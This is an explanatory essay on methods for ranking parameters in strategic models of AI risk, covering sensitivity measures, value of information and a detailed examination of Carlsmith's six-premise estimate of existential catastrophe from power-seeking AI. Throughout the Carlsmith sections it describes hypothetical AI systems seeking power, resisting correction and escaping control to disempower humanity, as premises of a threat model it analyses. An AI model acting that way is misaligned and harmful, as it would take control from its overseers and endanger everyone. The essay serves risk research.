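# Key parameters in strategic models of AI, and how to judge which variables matter most

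## What strategic models of AI are and how their parameters are ranked

A strategic model of AI is an explicit calculation that turns assumptions about AI and the people around it into an outcome or a recommended policy. The assumptions can concern technology (how fast computing power grows), safety (how often a safeguard fails) or human choices (whether a company would slow down if its rival did). The result may be the probability of a catastrophe, the length of delay that does the most good, or a date, such as the year AI takes over most programming work. These models range from a single line of multiplication that anyone can check by hand to simulations with dozens of equations.

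Researchers use strategic models of AI because the usual evidence is missing. Forecasters normally begin by asking how often similar events have happened before, but Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios, points out that many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no clear class of similar events to count. A model cannot supply the missing evidence, but it does make its author commit to numbers. A critic can then pick out the number that looks wrong and work out what follows from a better one.

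A strategic model also makes its user combine separate estimates. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay on how to set priorities in AI safety, distinguishes estimating single quantities (when advanced AI arrives, how fast it then improves, how hard it is to make safe) from combining them to guide action. It argues that very few people do the second, even though the right action often depends on how two estimates relate. For example, a research programme that needs fifteen years is a poor bet for someone who expects the decisive AI systems in ten, which they can see only by comparing the two figures.

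How far to trust a model's output depends on which inputs most affect it, and on whether their values were measured, estimated by experts or simply assumed. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output changes with its inputs. Engineers, environmental scientists and health economists have used it for decades. They have several measures of an input's importance, and these can give completely different results even for a model with three inputs.

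### Parameters, values and structure

A parameter is a quantity in a model whose value the modeller sets and can vary. In AI policy, "strategic parameter" has a narrower meaning. Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) report *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, defines strategic parameters as the features of the world that do most to shape the problem of governing advanced AI. He says they bear heavily on decisions because they determine which interventions would be fitting, needed, workable or helpful. People who disagree about these parameters end up with different strategies, so the parameters are cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question.

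Maas sorts the parameters into technical parameters (when advanced AI arrives, how it might do harm, whether anyone can align it with human intentions), deployment parameters (which actors are building it, and how many) and governance parameters (how well different legal and political instruments work). A companion review, LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, uses the same headings to map research on these parameters.

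His definition of a "strategic parameter" includes importance. A quantity in a model qualifies only if it bears on what somebody should do, which one can check by calculation. Even a quantity that is central to a formula may not qualify.

Convergence Analysis, which adopted the term "strategic parameters" from Maas, adds that these parameters differ in how fixed they are. Any relation between general intelligence and agency is fixed, whereas the existence of international safety standards depends on what governments do next. One actor may be able to change a parameter that another has to take as given. This affects which measure of importance to use. Someone who can change a parameter wants to know how much doing so would affect the outcome, while someone who is uncertain about a parameter wants to know whether finding out would be worth the effort.

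Arrival dates and failure rates are empirical parameters, meaning that they have true values that observation could in principle reveal. A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of waiting. At least when it expresses how much someone cares about the future, it is a value parameter, and no experiment can determine which rate is correct.

An example of a value parameter from health economics is the price that NICE, the British body that judges new medicines, puts on a year of life in good health. That price is about £20,000 to £30,000, according to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). If NICE raised it, some drugs that had failed the test would pass, though nothing about the drugs had changed. Analysts can still vary a value parameter to see how the result changes. *Estimating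 Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty* (2026) does this for vehicle design, tracing how uncertainty about what the designers want affects which design comes out best. But a large effect then points to a disagreement that people have to settle by argument or vote, and more data may not help.

A model also depends on its structure, meaning its equations, its steps and what it leaves out. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues warned that any analysis varies only some of a modeller's many assumptions and leaves doubt about the rest unexplored. Doubt of this sort about a model's form, rather than the values put into it, is called structural uncertainty. For example, the six steps in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's chain of probabilities may not be the right ones.

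An analysis can include some structural choices as switches with two or more settings. *Detail or uncertainty?* (2022), which covers models of energy systems, uses this method to rank a modelling choice together with ordinary parameters. The method only works for alternatives that somebody has thought of and programmed, so it leaves out any route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

### A small invented model

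The numbers in this example are invented, and they describe no real estimate of anything. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe, R, is the product of three probabilities:

R = a × b × c

Here a is the probability that AI capable of causing the catastrophe arrives within some period, b is the probability that it is misaligned (pursues aims its makers did not intend), given that it arrives, and c is the probability that safeguards fail, given that it arrives and is misaligned. The modeller thinks a lies between 0.6 and 0.9, b between 0.1 and 0.5, and c between 0.2 and 0.6, with every value in a range equally likely (a uniform distribution). She treats the three as independent, so learning one would not change her estimates of the others.

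The averages are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.4. The average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages, so the average of R is 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.09, a risk of 9 percent.

Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse here. Even if she knew that b was exactly 0.3, whether the AI turned out misaligned would still be a matter of chance. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, distinguish such chance, which no study can remove (aleatory uncertainty), from ignorance that a study could reduce (epistemic uncertainty). Where the mathematics allows it, they first average over the chance, then analyse the ignorance that remains. R is already such an average, so what remains to be ranked is the ignorance expressed by the ranges for a, b and c.

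### Elasticities and swings

The simplest measure is the proportional effect, or elasticity, which is the percentage by which the output changes when an input rises by one percent. If b rises by one percent, from 0.3 to 0.303, R also rises by one percent, from 0.09 to 0.0909. Because R is the product of a, b and c, all three have an elasticity of 1, whatever their values.

The three inputs tie by this measure. That is the right result for someone who can change them, since a government that could cut any one of the three probabilities by a tenth, at the same cost, would gain equally from each. But the measure doesn't account for the inputs' ranges, so an input known precisely ties with one that is pure guesswork. Elasticity is also a local measure. It is the same everywhere in a product, but in most models it depends on the input values at which it is calculated.

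A one-at-a-time swing accounts for each input's range. The analyst holds the other inputs at their central values, moves one from the bottom of its range to the top and records how much the output changes. Moving a gives a swing of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036. Moving b takes R from 0.03 to 0.15, a swing of 0.12, and moving c takes it from 0.045 to 0.135, a swing of 0.09. So b now ranks first, c second and a a distant third. Analysts usually draw the swings as horizontal bars with the longest on top, called a tornado chart because of its shape.

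Tornado charts are widely used, but methodologists have long criticized the practice of varying one input at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) explains the problem geometrically. If three inputs are the three dimensions of a cube, with their central values in the middle, moving one input at a time takes the analyst to the centre of each face but never to a corner. Every point visited lies on or inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills about half of the cube's volume.

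The sphere's share falls well below half as inputs are added. Saltelli and colleagues report that with ten inputs, a modest number for a simulation, the sphere fills only a quarter of one percent of the space of possible combinations, and the procedure tests nothing outside it.

Varying one input at a time often misses the most extreme results, which occur when several inputs are at the ends of their ranges together. In the invented model, moving one input at a time keeps R between 0.03 and 0.15. With all three inputs at their low ends, R is 0.012, and with all three at their high ends, it is 0.27. A reader of the tornado chart would take 15 percent for the worst case, although R can be almost twice that.

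Tests that vary one input at a time are sound if the model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Strategic models of AI are seldom linear, because chains of probabilities multiply and growth compounds. Most models in other fields are not linear either. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about 7 percent had a clearly linear model and 61 percent a clearly nonlinear one. They judged that 42 percent of the papers failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly.

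Varying one input at a time makes the results easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from that input. Jackson and colleagues describe an improvement that takes little extra work. When one input is set to its extreme, they average the output over the full distributions of the others instead of fixing each at a single best guess. This changes nothing in the invented model, because the mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means. It can change the results considerably in a model with curved relationships and thresholds.

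Such averaging doesn't show whether an input's effect changes sign, though, as it may in AI strategy. Convergence Analysis gives the example of arrival dates and the difficulty of alignment. Considering each separately, one might prefer advanced AI in twenty years to advanced AI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, the benefits of AI might make the earlier date better. An analyst who tests the effect of timing while assuming that alignment is hard will see that delay helps and may conclude that it always does.

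### Shares of the variance

Analysts explore combinations of extreme input values by varying all the inputs at once. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, records the output, and repeats the process, perhaps 100,000 times. The recorded results approximate the distribution of the output. For the invented model, this distribution has an average of 0.09 and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 0.046.

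This is uncertainty analysis, which shows how uncertain the output is but not which inputs cause that uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues found that 24 of the 280 papers they examined had done only uncertainty analysis and called it sensitivity analysis. The global approach requires someone to supply a probability distribution for every input. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) treats that requirement as the main practical difference from local methods, which need only a starting point.

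The usual way to share out the blame goes back to the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, who published it in 1993. It works on the variance, the average squared distance of the output from its mean. The first-order share of an input is

S(b) = Var(E[R given b]) / Var(R)

To calculate this ratio, one fixes b at some value, averages R over everything else, finds the variance of that average as b runs through its range, and divides by the variance of R. Saltelli and colleagues describe the result as the fraction of the variance in R that would disappear, on average, if one could fix b.

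In the invented model, a has variance 0.0075 and b and c each have variance 0.0133, because a uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12. With b fixed, the average of R is 0.75 × 0.4 × b = 0.3b, and the variance of this average across values of b is 0.3² × 0.0133 = 0.0012. The total variance of R is the average of R² minus the square of R's average, or 0.01021 − 0.0081 = 0.00211. The share due to b is therefore 0.0012 / 0.00211, or 57 percent. The same calculation gives 32 percent for c and 5 percent for a.

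The shares of the individual inputs add up to 94 percent of the variance. The remaining 6 percent comes from interactions, because b has a larger effect when c is high. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) sets out the full decomposition, which assigns a share of the variance to each single input, pair, triple and so on, with the shares adding up to 100 percent.

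A list of every triple would be tedious to read, so analysts usually also report each input's total share, a measure Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996. The total share is the input's first-order share plus the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. Here the total shares are about 6 percent for a, 62 percent for b and 37 percent for c. They sum to more than 100 percent because each interaction is counted once for every input involved.

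An analyst can use first-order shares to choose what to study next and total shares to simplify the model. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) calls an input noninfluential if its total share is close to zero, and the analyst can set such an input to a constant. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) explains that the gap between the total and first-order shares measures how much an input acts through interactions with other inputs. For b, the gap is small, at about five points.

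Variance shares can be misread in two ways. First, they are based on squares, which exaggerate differences between parameters. The swing of b is a little over three times that of a, but its variance share is eleven times as large. Second, they measure uncertainty about the risk, not the size of the risk. AI's arrival is still a major contributor to catastrophe, since there would be no risk if a were zero. The share for a is only 5 percent because the modeller thinks she already knows roughly what a is.

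### What is worth finding out

None of these measures mentions a decision. Suppose now that someone can delay the AI. A catastrophe would cost 100 in some unit, a delay costs 2, and a delay removes a fraction r of the risk. Nobody knows how much good a delay would do, so r is uniform between 0 and 0.6, with an average of 0.3, and independent of the rest. The net gain from delaying is

100 × R × r − 2

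On average that is 100 × 0.09 × 0.3 − 2 = 0.7. With nothing further to go on, the decision-maker should delay.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning a quantity before deciding. Suppose the decision-maker learns r and nothing else. The net gain from delay is then 9r − 2, which is negative when r is below 0.222. This happens 37 percent of the time, and she then cancels the delay and avoids a loss of between 0 and 2, or 1 on average. The value of learning r is therefore 0.37 × 1 = 0.37.

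If the oracle announces b, the net gain from delaying is 9b − 2. This is negative 31 percent of the time, by an average of 0.55 in those cases, so learning b is worth about 0.17. For c, the net gain is 6.75c − 2, which is negative 24 percent of the time, by an average of about a third of a unit, so learning c is worth 0.08. For a, the net gain is 3.6a − 2, which is still +0.16 when a is at its minimum of 0.6. The decision-maker therefore delays whatever value of a she hears, and learning it is worth nothing.

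| Input | Range | Elasticity of R | Swing in R | First-order share | Total share | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, AI arrives | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.036 | 5% | 6% | 0 |
| b, it is misaligned | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 57% | 62% | 0.17 |
| c, safeguards fail | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.09 | 32% | 37% | 0.08 |
| r, share of risk a delay removes | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.37 |

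On these numbers, the most valuable parameter to learn is r, how much good a delay would do, even though r does not appear in the formula for risk. Learning r would be worth 0.37. Learning a, b and c together would give the exact probability of catastrophe, but would be worth only about 0.23. A person allowed one question should therefore ask about r rather than about how likely catastrophe is.

That ranking comes from invented numbers, but the same effect occurs in real applications. Straub and colleagues begin with Switzerland's search for a nuclear waste repository, which has three candidate sites. Some geological unknowns change the probability that erosion will one day expose the waste, but not which site is best. Others affect that probability less but are more likely to change the choice of site, so they should be studied next.

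Their worked example shows the same thing in euros. Three protection systems cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros, and the expected losses with each are 5.31, 0.84 and 0.12 million, so the middle one has the lowest total. Learning the strength of the cheapest system is worth the most, 459,000 euros, even though the decision-maker does not intend to buy it, because she might find that it is good enough. Learning the strength of the most expensive system is worth nothing. Learning the cost factor for a failure is worth 2,000 euros, although it is uncertain by about a third of its mean.

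According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, which covers models in health economics, the value of information about a parameter is larger when the parameter is more uncertain, when it affects the net benefit more strongly, and when the decision is more uncertain. The invented example shows the effect of the last factor. If the cost of the delay falls from 2 to 0.5, delaying becomes so clearly right that learning b or c is no longer worth anything and learning r is worth about 0.02, even though misalignment still accounts for 57 percent of the variance in the risk.

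Variance shares and the value of information are more closely related than the table suggests. Jackson and colleagues treat reporting an estimate as a decision about which number to publish. Straub and colleagues show that if the penalty for a wrong number grows with the square of the error, an input's first-order variance share equals its value of information as a fraction of the value of learning everything. The variance share is therefore the right measure for someone whose only job is to publish an accurate estimate of the risk, but not necessarily for someone who must choose a policy.

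Calculating the value of information requires more inputs. The analyst needs a list of possible actions and a payoff for each, and the payoffs introduce value parameters. The 100 and the 2 are judgements about how bad things are, though only their ratio matters, since delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 2 percentage points. The analyst also needs probability distributions. Where nobody can defend one, some analysts use worst-case methods, which compare policies by how badly each could turn out. The calculated value is also an upper limit, because real studies leave some uncertainty. An actual experiment is worth less than the oracle's announcement, and its value approaches that limit only as the data accumulate.

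### Where the ranges come from

Every number in the table except the elasticities depends on ranges that somebody chose. Suppose a second modeller agrees about everything except the arrival of AI, which he feels he knows almost nothing about, so he sets a between 0.1 and 0.9. The first-order shares become 42 percent for a, 29 percent for b and 16 percent for c, which moves a from last place to first.

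His decision also changes, because the average risk drops to 0.06 and delay is no longer worthwhile on average. The value of learning a rises from 0 to 0.27, since good news about a slow arrival would confirm his choice and bad news would overturn it. Learning r is still worth most, at 0.36. The two modellers would rank the inputs differently although they use the same formula.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, rejects varying every parameter by the same percentage, a common way to avoid the argument about ranges. *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, from GAO's guidance on estimating the cost of public programmes, states that varying factors by a subjective plus or minus percentage "does not constitute a valid sensitivity analysis", and that analysts should document where each range comes from so that others can trace it.

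The invented model shows why. If each input is given a range of plus or minus 20 percent around its average, every swing is 0.036 and every first-order share is 33 percent. The differences disappear because using the same percentage range for every input ignores how uncertain the modeller was about each one. The procedure then measures only elasticity, with a larger step.

The ranking also depends on how likely the values within each range are. In the 2017 preprint of their review, Saltelli and colleagues say that a good method should respond to the shape of an input's distribution as well as its range. Suppose the modeller keeps b between 0.1 and 0.5 but thinks values near the middle are more likely, with the probability falling in a straight line on either side of 0.3. That halves the variance of b. Its share falls to 41 percent, and c overtakes it with 47 percent. The tornado chart would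 not change, because it uses only the endpoints.

Honest input ranges can produce an output so wide that it embarrasses whoever commissioned the model. Saltelli and colleagues report that earlier writers suspected modellers then "massage" the inputs until the result looks presentable. They add that in disputes over regulation, regulated parties tend to overstate uncertainty and regulators tend to understate it.

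A partial defence is to repeat the ranking under every distribution that a reasonable person might hold. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) proposes a strict standard, under which an input is robustly the most important if its lowest share under any of the distributions is higher than the highest share of any rival. The invented model fails this standard because the ranges overlap between the two modellers, with the share of a running from 5 to 42 percent and that of b from 29 to 57. A ranking that passes deserves much more trust than one that rests on a single set of guesses.

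### Inputs that move together

The modeller's assumption that b and c are independent is hard to believe. If alignment proves harder than expected, misaligned systems become more likely, and safeguards built by the same people with the same understanding probably also become weaker. In the extreme case where c always equals b + 0.1, each input keeps its old range, but the average risk rises from 0.09 to 0.10 and the variance nearly doubles, because the bad values now occur together.

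The variance shares can no longer be read as parts of a whole. Learning the value of b removes 95 percent of the variance, and so does learning the value of c, because either value reveals the other. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque explain that the variance can be decomposed into shares that sum to one only if the inputs are independent.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a team's earnings among players who helped each other. It pays each player the average of what they add on joining the team, taken over every possible order of joining. Shapley effects apply the same rule to a model's inputs, dividing variance instead of earnings. Iooss (2017) explains in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that they divide whatever a group of inputs contributes jointly among its members. In the extreme case above, b and c each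 receive 48 percent and a receives 4 percent, so the total is again 100 percent.

That accounting is tidy but a poor guide to research, because the 48 percent for b doesn't show that a study of b would resolve nearly all the uncertainty. The value of information is a better guide because it measures the effect of learning b, including whatever b reveals about c. The correlation between b and c alone doubles the value of learning b to 0.33, which moves misalignment from a distant second to a tie with r for first.

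Jackson and colleagues face the same problem with the four parameters that determine how air pollution raises the risk of stroke. They vary the four together because they are strongly correlated and any new data would inform all of them. Similarly, if one experiment would inform several inputs to a strategic model of AI, those inputs belong together in the ranking.

Strategic models with many inputs have also handled dependence in other ways. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters and 47 possible values in total, which give 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers asked experts for a forecast on each parameter, then used a computational method to find the four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. Clarke and colleagues mapped 26 parameters, with arrows showing how they influence each other and, through them, the probability of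 an existential catastrophe. The four scenarios depend on the quality of the experts' forecasts, and the map depends on Clarke and colleagues' judgement about which parameters influence which. Convergence Analysis calls the map relatively fragile because so much of it has to be right from the start.

### The choice of output

Even with fixed ranges and correlations, an input's importance depends on the output being measured. With the original, independent numbers, misalignment accounts for the most variance in the risk R, at 57 percent. If the output is instead the risk given that the AI arrives, which is b × c, a drops out and b rises to 61 percent. If it is the net gain from delay, r leads with 49 percent, followed by b with 22, c with 12 and a with 2, and interactions account for the remaining 15. All of these rankings are correct, so a modeller who reports the most important parameter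 should also name the output.

Whether an input is worth learning depends on the decision-maker's values as well as on facts. If the cost of the delay rises to 6, perhaps because the decision-maker cares more about patients who would have to wait for new medicines, delay loses 3.3 on average. Setting any one of the four inputs to its most alarming value does not make delay worthwhile, so by the measure used above none of them is worth learning. But if all four are at their most alarming values together, a delay costing 6 prevents an expected loss of 16.2. Information about all four can therefore change the decision, and an analyst who tested the inputs one at a time would miss this and report that nothing was worth studying. Straub and colleagues note that the values of separate pieces of information need not add up to the value of the whole, and may fall short of it.

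## Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities

One of the most closely examined strategic models of AI multiplies six probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used it to estimate the probability that AI systems will escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks, and twelve reviewers gave their own estimates.

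Carlsmith writes about what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. In a later, shorter version of the report, he compares building them to building "a second advanced species". He worries that a capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek power and resist correction, because power helps with almost any objective.

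### The six premises

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65 percent.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
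5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future: 95 percent.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent. Multiplying only the first few terms gives the probability of reaching that stage. On these numbers, the first four terms give a 13.5 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and a little over a third of such failures become existential catastrophes.

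All six numbers are Carlsmith's own judgement. The first rests on his forecast of AI progress, informed by earlier research at Open Philanthropy. He put the second below 100% because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans. He was torn on the third, because he expected it to be very hard to make a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he also thought ordinary testing would expose many faults before release and few companies would want to deploy something they could not trust. The fourth and fifth depend on how well people respond to early accidents. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought the world might well respond effectively after a shock of that size.

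In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he did not publish new values for the premises. Earlier arrival dates alone can't explain the revision, because making premise 1 certain raises the product only to 7.9 percent, and making premise 2 certain as well raises it only to 9.9 percent. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or have allowed more for catastrophes that the six premises leave out. He had originally suggested adding a percentage point or two for those.

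### Ranking the premises

As in the invented model, every premise has an elasticity of 1, so cutting any of the six by a tenth lowers the estimate from 5.1 to 4.6 percent. Cutting each premise by ten percentage points instead ranks them only by how small their probabilities are. Ten points off premise 3, which is at 40 percent, removes a quarter of the risk, while ten points off premise 6, at 95 percent, removes about a tenth. A more useful ranking needs a range for each premise.

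Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises together and got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He did not report how much each premise contributed to the wider range.

The reviews allow a rough ranking because nine of the twelve reviewers gave a probability for every premise. A group of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) did the same, and their final median answers date from May 2023.

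| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest to highest | Highest divided by lowest | Same, leaving out the most sceptical reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 25% to 90% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 5.3 | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 10% to 90% | 9 | 9 | 25% |
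| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 190 | 4.8 | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 2 | 2 | 40% |

Moving a premise from the lowest reviewer's value to the highest multiplies the final risk by the ratio in the fourth column, whatever values the other premises take. The difficulty of alignment has by far the largest ratio, and disempowerment has the second largest. But both rank that high because of one reviewer, who wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all and put the overall risk at 0.00002 percent. Without that reviewer, premise 4 has the largest ratio and the others are much closer together.

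The superforecasters thought APS systems and hard alignment were more likely than Carlsmith did, but they still estimated a far lower risk because they expected people to contain the damage. They also gave premise 6 a probability of only 40 percent. That premise is partly about values, since it depends on how good a future run by AI systems could be, and a forecasting record is little help in judging that.

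### Means and medians

In 2022 a health economist argued that people who multiply single best guesses greatly overestimate the risk. The argument was based on a survey of 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that they assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to separate an AI out of control from one that people deliberately use to cause extinction.

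A computer then created 5,000 imaginary respondents. For each respondent and each question, it copied the answer of a randomly chosen real person, so an imaginary respondent might combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of alignment. It then multiplied together each imaginary respondent's answers.

Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty were 50 percent or higher. The economist summarised them with the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the 5,000 odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts that root back into a probability. The result was 1.6 percent. Averaging the answers to each question in the same way first, then multiplying the averages, had given 18.7 percent.

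To find which premises drove the spread, the economist compared the runs that ended below 3 percent with those that ended above 35 percent. Answers about incentives were similar in both groups, but answers about disempowerment and deliberate misuse differed sharply. Answers of 20 percent or less on the difficulty of alignment were common in the low-risk runs and almost absent from the high-risk ones. The economist mainly recommended studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, but the closing pages instead describe the ease of alignment as the best early sign. The experts also differed most from everyone else on containment. They put the chance that people would fail to contain such a system at roughly 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for the rest.

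The claim that the risk is really 1.6 percent runs into the rule about averages that gave the invented model its 9 percent. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. With independent inputs the last term vanishes, so spreading each input more widely around the same average leaves the mean of the product unchanged.

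Uncertainty about the six probabilities can lower the typical risk estimate without changing the expected risk. If each of the six steps has a probability of exactly 60 percent, the product is 4.7 percent. Now suppose that each step is equally likely to have a probability of 30 percent or 90 percent, independently of the others. Each step still averages 60 percent and the product still averages 4.7 percent, but the median product falls to 2.0 percent, and the product is below its average about two times in three. A few very high products, up to 53 percent when all six probabilities are 90 percent, offset the many low ones.

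The same is true of the survey data. The plain averages of the answers multiply to 9.7 percent, and the plain average of the 5,000 simulated results is also 9.7 percent, so the simulation gave no reason to expect catastrophe less often than the answers already implied. The overall probability can't be 1.6 percent, because the 7.6 percent of runs with a risk above 35 percent contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, on their own.

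The economist borrowed the technique from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations when simple estimates predict a great many. The technique works there because the question is how likely it is that there are no other civilisations, and wider uncertainty makes that more likely even if the average number stays enormous. But the output of Carlsmith's chain is already a probability, and someone who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent should bet as if it were 10 percent.

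The economist largely conceded the point about betting, saying there was no strong reason to prefer one average over the other, but replied that no single average is a good guide to action. Suppose a careless electrician wired some of the houses in a district. Those houses have a 50 percent chance of fire each year, and the rest have a 1 percent chance. An owner who knows only the district's average will buy expensive insurance, while one who finds out who wired the house will either sell it or stop worrying. The economist argued that funders should likewise put more money into finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk.

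This claim about the value of information holds only if the spread in estimates reflects something people could discover, which is doubtful here. A survey in which some people answer 5 percent and others 90 percent shows that they disagree, but not that learning some fact would move everyone to one figure or the other.

The assumption of independence matters more than the choice of average. Picking each answer from a different person removes any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic at every step. When the economist instead multiplied each real respondent's own answers, the mean risk rose from 9.7 to 17.3 percent, though unanswered questions may account for some of the gap. In the six-step example, if one forecaster gives every step 30 percent, another gives every step 90 percent, and one of them is right about everything, the average risk is 27 percent instead of 4.7.

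The 1.6 percent also depended on a few extreme answers. Dropping the lowest and highest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7 percent.

### Adding dates to the chain

The same economist later changed the form of the model rather than its probabilities. Carlsmith's chain has a deadline but no dates within it, so it cannot represent the order of events. For example, someone might solve alignment before a dangerous system causes damage, or a nuclear war might destroy civilisation before an AI could take over.

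In each run of the new version, the computer used the survey answers to draw dates for the invention of AI, an AI catastrophe and a complete solution to alignment. It also added a small risk of unrelated disasters. An AI catastrophe counted only if it came before both the alignment solution and any unrelated disaster. The economist fixed the probability of each step at its average so that the result couldn't be attributed to the earlier essay's sampling method. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 percent to 6.7 percent.

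The dates explain the reduction. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and the race gives their view some weight. Part of the reduction only moved probability to other disasters. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to solve alignment.

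The economist therefore concluded that researchers had put too much effort into the values in AI risk models and too little into their structure. Researchers had many ways to estimate values, including expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with biology, but a search of the main forums had found only one published structure with numbers attached, Carlsmith's. More precise values cannot correct a chain that has the wrong steps, and work on the dates had cut the estimate by about a third.

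The result shows that structure matters, but not that it matters more than the values assigned to the premises. A cut of a third is small compared with the disagreement over premise 4 alone, where the highest reviewer's answer is nine times the lowest. The estimate also could only fall, because the new version added ways for an AI catastrophe not to happen and no new ways for it to happen.

Allowing for several takeover attempts would instead have raised Carlsmith's result. The economist's model has only one AI that might take over, but people who contain one such system may still have to contain the next. If, for example, there were three independent attempts, each with a 40 percent chance of disempowering humanity, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Replacing Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5 with 78 percent doubles his result to 10 percent. He worded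 the premise to cover all power-seeking taken together, so he may have allowed for this already, but a reader who pictured a single incident when choosing a number would not have.

### Must everything go wrong, or everything go right?

In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires all six things to happen, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Some critics think the reverse, that disaster is the default and survival requires a series of things to go right.

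Whether the chain lists steps towards catastrophe or conditions for survival can change the estimate, because people choose numbers in response to the question in front of them. Someone who thinks each of six steps towards catastrophe is "probable", and writes 80 percent each time, gets a 26 percent risk of catastrophe. The same person, asked about six conditions for survival and equally inclined to write 80 percent, gets a 26 percent chance of survival and a 74 percent risk of catastrophe. Consistent probabilities would give the same risk either way, since someone who gives a premise 40 percent would give its opposite 60 percent.

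Carlsmith knew of the problem, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give a premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and then rewrote both versions to describe how things go well. All the versions agreed on about 5 percent. He did not think this proved much, because he had tried to make them consistent and was used to thinking in his original six steps. In a reply to a critic of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things the claim requires.

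The superforecasters' answers suggest that the problem is real. Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but they gave 1 percent when asked for the probability that all six were true. Some of that gap may arise because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

The critic who argued most strongly for disaster as the default used only three premises. He gave 85 percent to the arrival of APS systems, 95 percent to alignment being hard and 95 percent to catastrophe if both are true, which multiply to 77 percent. Carlsmith's short version also has three premises but gives 5 percent, so the number of premises can't explain the difference. The estimates differ because the critic expects many groups to build these systems, any one of which could cause the catastrophe, and expects governments to mishandle whatever warnings they get. He thinks safety would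 require somebody to build an aligned system first and then use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

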